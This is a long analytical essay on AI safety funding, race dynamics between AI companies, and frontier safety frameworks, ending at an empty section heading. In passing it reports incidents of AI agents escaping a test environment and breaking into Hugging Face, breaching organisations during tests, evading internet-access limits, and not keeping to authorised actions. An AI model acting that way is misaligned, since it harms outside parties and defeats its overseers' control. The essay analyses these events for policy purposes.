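Early estimates of AI safety spending measured different things. The Centre for Effective Altruism put spending across the field at about $9 million in 2017. For 2019, 80,000 Hours used Open Philanthropy's grants database to estimate that effective altruist funders spent about $40 million. In *The Precipice*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gave a range of $10 million to $50 million for 2020. The field surely grew between 2017 and 2019, but these figures can't show by how much, because the 2019 estimate covers only one group of donors.

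Grant databases show that in 2022 Open Philanthropy spent about $73 million on AI safety, Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund about $7 million, and the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals, about $5 million. They also show that the FTX Future Fund, funded by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, promised about $32 million between February and August. FTX went bankrupt in November, and many recipients had to return their later grants.

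These four sums add up to $117 million, but the total is approximate. Some of the FTX money never reached its intended recipients. The Long-Term Future Fund got about 40% of its money from Open Philanthropy, so the total counts some dollars twice. Large grants also distort the annual figures. For example, Open Philanthropy gave the Center for Human-Compatible AI $11 million in 2021 to last five years.

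Dividing $117 million by the 400 people McAleese counted for 2022 gives about $290,000 per person. At a rounded $300,000 per person, the roughly 1,000 people he counted outside the big AI companies in 2025 would have cost about $300 million a year. This estimate is crude, but nobody seems to have published a comparable total for 2026.

### New pledges in 2025 and 2026

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is still a central funder. It gave $36 million to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that OpenAI asked to investigate after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). That is about half of what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in all of 2022, though the grant may cover several years.

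Tuna and Moskovitz gave away more than $600 million in fiscal 2025, according to Forbes India's *Change agents*. That total covers all their causes, and global health has received the largest share of their giving so far. AI safety had received about 12% of Open Philanthropy's grants by 2023. The same share of $600 million would be $72 million, and the true figure is probably higher because the couple have been increasing their AI safety grants. Money is evidently not the only shortage, as Coefficient Giving is also looking for people to start new organisations. Its *Project Tailwind* website describes "critical, unsolved problems that no one owns".

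The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has promised much more. It committed $25 billion in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money, then pledged in March 2026 to give at least $1 billion within a year, as WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reported. In 2024 it granted only $7.6 million. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) identified two safety grants in that total, worth $1.95 million together.

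Only part of the $1 billion is safety spending. The money also goes to medical research, jobs and community programmes. The part closest to safety, called AI resilience, covers the safety of AI models, protection for young users, and defences against both natural and AI-enabled biological threats. The OpenAI Foundation's main announcements do not give a separate figure for model safety. In October 2026 the Foundation awarded $50 million, none of it for safety work, to the 163 community groups, arts organisations and local news outlets listed in its *Supporting Communities* (2026).

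OpenAI the company has made a $1 billion commitment separate from the Foundation's. It consists of AI tools, training and technical help to protect essential American services from cyberattacks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026). The company's direct support for independent safety research is much smaller. In February it gave $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a research fund that AISI created, bringing the fund to more than £27 million, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*.

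The largest potential source of funding is Anthropic's wealth. The company went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price. Anthropic also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund. But many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, and charities working on global health and animal welfare also hope to receive some of the money, according to WFTV's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

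Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy as a whole if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. One percent of that would be $400 million, more than AI safety work outside the AI companies seems to cost now. Spending that money well would be harder than raising it. Lightcone Commons, a new platform where donors share expert assessments of applicants, expected to distribute only about $20 million in its first round, according to one of its evaluators (thezvi, 2026, *Introducing Lightcone Commons*).

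Much of this money would disappear if AI companies lost most of their value. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked how likely the leading companies were to lose around 80% of their value within two years, and suspected that Tallinn and Moskovitz were also heavily exposed. One person he consulted cited a 10% estimate from Anthropic's Claude but would have guessed higher. Another thought a crash might not matter much, because safety funding would be worth less if AI progress had slowed. This is reasonable if a crash does slow AI progress, but if the technology keeps improving, safety groups could lose their funding when they need it most, as FTX's grantees did in 2022.

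### Safety spending against data-centre spending

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 (Tom's Hardware, 2026, *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026, up 77%...*). That is about 2,400 times the estimated $300 million spent on safety work outside the big AI companies.

Including company staff changes the ratio considerably. The top salary advertised for a data scientist on OpenAI's safety team was $325,000, according to InternetUA. Doubling that to cover offices, benefits and computing gives $650,000 per person, or about $242 million for the 373 people Glass.ai counted.

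| What counts as safety spending | Estimated annual cost | Capital spending per safety dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Staff outside the big AI companies | $300 million | About $2,400 |
| The same, plus 373 company staff | $542 million | About $1,340 |
| The same, with twice as many company staff | $785 million | About $920 |

The estimate in the last row allows for the companies' complaint that Glass.ai missed many of their people. It may still leave out much of the computing power the companies use for safety experiments, which could cost more than the salaries.

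Capital spending is also an imperfect denominator. It pays for buildings and chips that last for years, whereas most safety money goes on a single year's wages. Much of the equipment runs search engines, advertising and ordinary cloud services, which have little to do with transformative AI. But the $725 billion leaves out the salaries of the researchers who make AI more capable, and everything other companies spend on their own data centres. Comparing the numbers of safety and capability researchers would be fairer, but the companies don't publish those either.

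A lopsided ratio of AI development to safety work doesn't prove that safety is underfunded, since making something safe can cost far less than building it. In the discussion of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, one participant said that the Human Genome Project needed only about 3,000 researchers, a figure he got from ChatGPT, and argued that a few thousand talented people can make progress on a major technical problem. Another replied that this might be enough, but that having too few people would be much worse than having too many. The genome researchers also had a fairly clear idea of what they had to do, and their task didn't grow while they worked, whereas safety researchers study a technology that is still being developed.

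## Whether commercial incentives produce enough safety work

A lopsided budget matters less for harms that lose AI companies money, such as repeated product failures that drive customers away. But the worst harms would fall mostly on people who never bought the product, and could cost far more than the company is worth. Commercial incentives are probably too weak to prevent those harms, and by late 2026 some AI company leaders were saying so.

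### Costs that fall on other people

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than those who cause it, such as the smoke from a factory. An AI company could create one when it decides how much safety work to do. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose a company could delay a new model to do more safety work. The delay would cost the company $20 billion and lower the chance of a disaster by one percentage point. The disaster would cost the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year's economic output. The company is worth $1 trillion and can't lose more than that, because its shareholders don't have to pay its debts if it goes bankrupt.

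On average, the delay saves the company 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. The delay costs $20 billion, so a company that cares only about money releases the model on time. Society would save 1% of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion, which is fifty times the cost.

The company would delay only if this lowered the chance of disaster by at least two percentage points, while a reduction of a fiftieth of a percentage point would be enough to justify the delay for society. Any precaution that reduces the risk by an amount between those two thresholds is worth taking, but the company has no financial reason to take it. A company worth $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's value when it went public, would make the same choice, because the delay would save it $15 billion in expected losses, which is less than the delay would cost. A court couldn't fix the problem afterwards either, since a company worth $1 trillion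 can't pay $100 trillion in damages.

The example leaves out what society loses by waiting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalled that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If the delay held up cures and other benefits worth more than $1 trillion, society would be better off without the delay. The example also assumes that executives care only about money, but a global disaster would also hurt them and their families. That gives them a personal reason for caution, though they would bear only a tiny share of the harm to the world's eight billion people.

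### Competition and the race model

Competition can make companies careless even if they would suffer as much as anyone from a disaster. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a simple mathematical model of this. It has the following parts:

- Some number of teams, *n*, compete to build the first powerful AI.
- Each team has a capability, *c*, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill matters much more than cutting corners.
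- Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*. The "enmity", *e*, runs from 0 (the team doesn't care who wins) to 1 (losing is as bad as a disaster).

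Armstrong and his co-authors then looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own safety level. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/*µ*, and winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival. But lowering safety also makes any win riskier, and because the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, it loses ε/*n*. The gain and the loss are equal at *s* = *µ*/(*en*), which is the equilibrium safety level. If that number is 1 or more, teams choose complete safety. More teams or more enmity therefore mean less safety.

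The risk also depends on what the teams know. Their formulas give the following chances of disaster when enmity is 1 and *µ* is 2:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities is dangerous because a team can use it to judge when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows it is weak also knows it has little chance of winning unless it cuts corners. When every team knows how capable all the teams are, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so it takes almost no precautions if the second team is close behind.

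More teams make the race safer if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With enmity at 0.5 and *µ*, the importance of skill, at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks with safety in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. When enmity and *µ* are both low, the race can also be safer if teams know everyone's capability rather than only their own.

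In 2013 the authors thought real developers knew almost nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, because no one knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now know far more about each other because they compare their models on public tests. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want companies to share more about how AI is progressing and how much of their own research AI does. This could tell rivals still more about each other, but they believe that most leading American and Chinese companies already understand the industry's general technical trends. If so, publishing those trends would hardly change the race. Publishing safety practices might even help, since a company that can see its rivals being careful has less reason to cut corners. The model doesn't include this effect, because it covers only what teams know about capability.

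The model also assumes that there is a single winner, that each team chooses its safety level only once, and that the disaster is either total or doesn't happen, so nobody learns from a near miss. In a discussion titled *AI arms race* on the forum LessWrong, a reader proposed adding a government regulator and argued that developers need at least some safety for their systems to work in the real world. The model is still useful for showing that a race can be dangerous even when every team dreads the disaster, but its simplifications mean that the percentages in the table are not forecasts.

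### The case for relying on the market

Customers pay for reliable AI, which gives companies a strong reason to supply it. Investors also punish failures. In February 2023, Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day after Google's chatbot Bard made a factual error in an advertisement, though investors were probably also worried about competition from Microsoft.

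Some safety research also improves products enough that companies don't need persuading to fund it. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for training AI on people's choices between pairs of behaviours, which helps when people can't write down exactly what they want. OpenAI later used it to make language models follow instructions, and reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times larger. OpenAI then trained ChatGPT with the same method.

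Companies may also have to pay for the damage they cause. According to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in September 2026 that AI companies face "significant liability" and already have an incentive to train their models only as fast as they safely can. On this view, a company that takes too many risks will have to pay damages, and its rivals will learn from its mistake.

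Competition for staff can raise standards too. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few recruits have done this, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, liked the idea but worried that some candidates might cite a practice merely to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits.

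Commercial release also gives society time to adapt. If companies release slightly better models every few months, schools can change their exams and banks can fix their security before the next models arrive. People can also find failures while they are still small. A laboratory that worked in secret for ten years and then released everything at once would not give people this chance.

Finally, governments might make things worse by intervening. Fist and colleagues favour preparing to slow AI development, but they aren't certain that the benefits of slowing it would outweigh the harms. They worry that regulation could backfire, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

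### Which harms each argument covers

The market is best at producing safety work when the people harmed are paying customers, because they notice the harm, know whose product caused it, and can stop paying. An AI company therefore has a commercial reason to stop its product from losing a customer's invoices, even if it doesn't care about transformative AI.

Outsiders have less protection, because the threat of a lawsuit deters a company only if it expects victims to trace the damage to it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised its own test was responsible, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). A company with weaker security might have missed the attack or never found out who was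 behind it.

AI companies have less commercial incentive to prevent job losses than product failures, because people can lose jobs when the product works as intended. If an AI system replaces a firm's accountants, the firm is satisfied, and the accountants generally can't sue the company that made the system. Gradual release might give them time to retrain, but only if competition doesn't force companies to release new models faster than people can adapt.

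The externality argument is strongest for mass-casualty attacks and loss of control, where the damage could far exceed what any company could pay. Reputation is also a weaker safeguard against these harms, because a company may have had no smaller accidents that would put customers off, and its reputation hardly matters after a large enough disaster. Amodei wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, but in a passage thezvi quotes, he rejects the claim that liability alone is enough.

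Gradual release also fails if the danger arises before a model goes on sale. One of the two OpenAI models involved in the Hugging Face attack was a research prototype that the company never meant to release, so the public had no chance to adapt to it.

The race argument depends on how much a company gains by finishing first. Chatbot makers have repeatedly caught up with each other, so a careful company can probably launch a few months late without losing much. Finishing first would matter more with recursive self-improvement, in which AI does much of the work of building its successors, because the first company to achieve it might use its lead to pull further ahead. Companies would know this and have more reason to race.

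### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to work out, within four years, how to control AI much smarter than people. The promise is a good test of these arguments because few customers were asking for this research. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike led the project, called Superalignment.

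Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other teams. Leike said that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power, and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that OpenAI had never come close to providing the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for more computing power. Fortune's sources were anonymous, and some may have had grievances. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and OpenAI doesn't seem to have published figures that would disprove it.

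OpenAI's promise of computing power to its safety team was smaller than it sounded, since it was a share of only what the company had secured by mid-2023. If OpenAI's total supply had then doubled every year, the promised amount would have been only about 1.25% of the total by mid-2027. OpenAI apparently failed to provide even that. The same chips could run ChatGPT or train the next model, so every hour the safety team used them had an obvious commercial cost. The benefit of the safety work was uncertain, and much of it would have gone to people outside the company.

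### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies asked for outside help in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. The signatories said the companies might be close to automating AI research, and that systems could then improve too fast for people to understand or control. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

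They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown, but didn't yet ask anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared their position to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, though all would do better if everyone cooperated. A slowdown would also be expensive for people outside the industry, since about a third of American wealth is in shares whose value depends on AI, according to Axios.

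The letter is good evidence that people at these companies feel the pressure that the race model describes. The complaint extended beyond safety teams, since the signers outnumbered the 373 safety staff in Olson's column by more than three to one, although they came from a wider group of companies. But they risked little by signing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording, so the letter was less of a rebellion than it might appear. One signer, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

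OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face attack, but kept developing and releasing more capable models, including GPT-6 Astra in early September. Within days, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quoted a blog post by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. He believed that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

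### Amodei's plan and his rivals' replies

Amodei's September essay made a more detailed proposal. He had become convinced that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up AI research and the Hugging Face attack had shown that a large group of agents could pursue a goal nobody had given them. He feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

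He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. By 2026 he thought another year or two could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers could study the failures of existing models. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules and report incidents.
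2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as each side can verify that the other is complying.

Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. The second is harder because competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. Felstead (2025) warned in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that companies might avoid even useful cooperation on safety for fear of an antitrust investigation. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons.

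Altman agreed that companies needed to pace AI development and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities could be worse than releasing them gradually, because the strongest systems would stay inside the companies and everyone else would have less warning of what those systems could do.

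Amodei's rivals could support the plan without giving up much immediately, and Anthropic had commercial reasons to propose it. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Alberto noted in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that some readers dismissed the essay as marketing. A coordinated slowdown could also help the leading companies keep their lead. Amodei may still be right about the danger, but these motives are a good reason to judge the plan by what the companies do.

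Zuckerberg disagreed with the whole approach, arguing that each company could ensure its own safety. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse AI agent for several months without waiting for others to do the same. This is evidence for the market case, since such a delay is costly. But Muse is a product for the public, and Meta could expect to suffer if it harmed its users, so the delay is weaker evidence about how Meta would treat a danger that fell mainly on others.

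Zuckerberg also said that companies should use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of racing towards recursive self-improvement. Similarly, if automated AI research became too dangerous, Fist and colleagues would want companies to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. They think companies would need incentives to do this, while Zuckerberg expects companies to do it on their own. The profits from serving customers may support his view, unless a company expects to earn far more by being the first to automate research.

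In October, Forlini (2026) wrote in *Meta's Muse models reach the AI frontier* that Meta had caught up with the leaders and ended any hope of pacing them, since coordination fails if one party refuses to comply. This may be too strong, because an agreement among the other companies could still ease the pressure. But in the race model, the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead, so a strong rival outside the agreement leaves the others less room for caution.

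### How the evaluator pledge worked in practice

By mid-October, six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had office space at Anthropic, company computers, and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of Anthropic's models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly without revealing the redacted material.

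Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks continued, but it gave its other evaluators less freedom. SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs the company's approval to publish.

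In November, thezvi called the original commitment excellent but concluded that the companies hadn't fully delivered employee-like access, partly because they had intellectual property to protect. Details of how a company trains a model can be valuable to its rivals and also essential for judging whether the model is safe. The companies also choose their own evaluators, so an evaluator who wants to be invited back has some reason to soften criticism, even if the contract allows complete frankness.

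METR's staff started work at Anthropic about a month after Amodei's promise, and they have more access than outsiders normally get. They can tell the public if they find something alarming, but they cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing a model.

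## What AI companies have promised to do when a model becomes dangerous

The company that builds a dangerous model decides whether to release it. Most leading AI companies have published rules for this decision, called frontier safety frameworks. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both paused valuable work on safety grounds, so they will sometimes accept a real loss. But most of these pauses followed accidents, and in the same year Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards.

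### The Seoul commitments

Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each company would state what level of risk it considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. If it couldn't keep a model's risk below that level, it would not develop or release the model.

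METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published frameworks. Ten of them signed in Seoul, and the other two, Magic and Nvidia, joined later. The six original signatories missing from the list are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi. IBM and Samsung weren't competing to build the most capable models, so their absence matters little, but Mistral and Zhipu were among the leading developers in Europe and China. Another Chinese developer, DeepSeek, never signed.

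xAI had published only a draft document by the deadline, and finalised it in August 2025. That month, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and taken weeks to publish details of the model's safety tests.

### How a framework works

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all follow roughly the same sequence, though they differ at every step. Each company first names the abilities that worry it and decides how much of each would be dangerous. It then tests its models, adds safeguards to any model that reaches a dangerous level, and decides whether to release it.

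AI companies differ in which dangerous abilities their policies cover. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI chose abilities that could cause severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy, so even a very large loss of jobs probably wouldn't qualify if it were gradual. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds nuclear and radiological weapons, large-scale manipulation, and AI that undermines human control. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July covers chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research, but has no threshold for hacking.

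Thresholds differ just as much, even for the same ability. Anthropic considers AI research automated if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if they double the pace of AI progress, fitting two years of ordinary progress into one. Suppose developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. AI would then have to help produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a single year.

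OpenAI's highest threshold for AI research requires either a superhuman AI researcher or several months of progress at five times the 2024 speed. Judged only on speed, a model that tripled the pace of progress would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's. Google's nearest equivalent is progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which it does not quantify.

OpenAI runs automated tests to find out whether a model has reached a threshold, and chooses in advance which scores should raise concern. It can follow these tests with slower studies by experts. Google sets an "alert threshold" below each danger level to give itself time to prepare. It may adjust the alert threshold if a model reaches it but Google judges that the model is still far from the danger level. This is sensible if the test was too easy, but it leaves the decision to change the threshold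 with Google itself.

Anthropic has found that tests often fail to show whether a model is dangerous. In February, Anthropic (2026) explained that its models now pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Laboratory trials with people would be better evidence, but they take so long that stronger models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic therefore publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it presents its evidence and assesses whether the benefits of its models justify the risks.

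The last two steps, safeguards and the decision, depend mostly on judgement:

| | OpenAI | Google | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong must safeguards be? | Enough to "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Enough to make the remaining risk acceptable | At least as strong as its present ones for chemical and biological weapons; it recommends more for the whole industry |
| Must development wait for them? | Yes, at the highest level | Not for safeguards against misuse | Only in certain competitive situations |
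| Who decides? | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | An unspecified "governance function" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| What if a rival is less careful? | OpenAI may relax its safeguards, under conditions | Google may count its own model as adding less risk | Anthropic may go ahead, if its board and trustees approve |

All three companies make some allowance for careless rivals. They reason that withholding a dangerous model protects few people if criminals can already use a similar one from another company. But this makes each company's caution depend partly on the least careful developer, as in the race model. OpenAI tries to limit the problem by promising to announce any relaxation and to remain more careful than the rival. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust hold no shares in the company and choose some of its directors.

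### GPT-6 Astra, from threshold to release

OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and build working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

On 6 August 2026 OpenAI concluded that it couldn't rule out this level for Astra, an unreleased model. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and said it would ask government agencies and safety organisations to test the model.

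OpenAI then gathered more evidence, which it described on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. Some of the answers might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a private test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs code from web pages in Google's Chrome. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also exploited two flaws that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the underlying computer. Astra became the first model that OpenAI designated as Critical.

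OpenAI deserves some credit for applying its most serious label to its own flagship model within four weeks. The evidence was strong, but the company had a commercial reason to question it.

It is less clear that OpenAI followed its framework's rule for Critical models, which is to "halt further development" until it has specified the safeguards and security controls such a model needs. OpenAI had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. However, it continued some training and testing of Astra during August, and on 28 August it restarted a large training run for future versions. On 18 August it still described the revision of the framework as future work. It listed the necessary safeguards in the announcement of Astra's designation.

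OpenAI could reasonably reply that the security rules it introduced in August were the missing standard, and that it had stopped any work that didn't meet them. But outsiders can't tell when OpenAI decided on the standard, or whether it chose one that Astra could already meet.

The decision to release Astra shows how much depends on the phrase "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI tested whether people could trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, and Astra refused 91.5% of those requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve got past the model's own refusals, but OpenAI had other safeguards behind them and judged the protection sufficient. The framework sets no acceptable failure rate, so nobody can show that OpenAI broke the rule. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on LessWrong, had already made this complaint about the standard for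 High models, arguing that sufficiently minimising the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger and so specifies very little.

Even so, the designation changed the product. OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, and planned to extend them later to people defending computer systems. It also warned customers that the new checks would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. OpenAI's willingness to inconvenience paying customers suggests that it took its framework seriously.

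### The pauses of 2026

The pauses at OpenAI were more disruptive than the restrictions on Astra, but they followed an accident. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools on its research computers, then reviewed each task before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding success) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed this on 18 August.

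OpenAI continued smaller training runs under stricter rules but kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. On 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experiments. It reported high costs and research delays, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

Anthropic also paused some work. On 31 August, it said it had halted outside evaluations of its models' hacking abilities and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, it had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests.

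OpenAI announced another pause in late September, after an agent in training got round limits on its internet access. The company said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that training would resume only when OpenAI was confident it had additional safeguards in place.

On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release to the public in October. According to Reuters' account of the story, the model had not reliably kept to authorised actions during internal tests. This is probably the best evidence that safety testing can override a commercial plan, because OpenAI held back a product before it had harmed any customers. However, the problem was the model's behaviour, whereas the thresholds in OpenAI's framework measure ability.

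The pauses show that these companies can stop expensive work quickly, which nobody could have assumed in 2022, when OpenAI had never practised it. They are weaker evidence that the frameworks bind the companies. OpenAI's summer pause began before the company had any reason to think Astra might be Critical, and Anthropic paused even though, six months earlier, it had deleted its promise to do so. Each company also decided how much work to stop and when to resume. A delay of a few weeks doesn't show what either would do if a safe release required waiting a year while a rival caught up.

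### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. It removed that commitment in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic also cited the slow progress of government regulation and the uncertain test results, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Some of the measures it might need were more than any single company could carry out. The research institute RAND had concluded that protecting a model from the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible"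 and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher safety levels so loosely that it could easily meet them, but it decided to admit the problem openly. It now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits only to the first.

Some promises to delay remain, but they apply only to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that can automate AI research:

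- If Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If all the competitors with such models have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good.

Neither promise applies when a company is in a close race with a careless competitor, which is when it is under the most pressure to relax its precautions. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate, as any company is.

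The old promise was also weaker than it looked. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research group GovAI write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that in 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. A year later it widened the exception to cover any competitor about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund had therefore already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

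They disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably. Under the old rules, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive measures, which gave Anthropic a reason not to admit it. They thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about what it would do than to leave in place a promise it wouldn't keep. Anthropic had not lowered any existing protections, and its Risk Reports also cover some models it uses only internally. But they noted that a pause would have alarmed governments in a way that a report will not, and they feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the added openness.

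I find their case for honesty persuasive, but it doesn't remove the conflict with Anthropic's promise in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it couldn't keep below its threshold. That promise had no exception for careless competitors.

### Companies as their own judges

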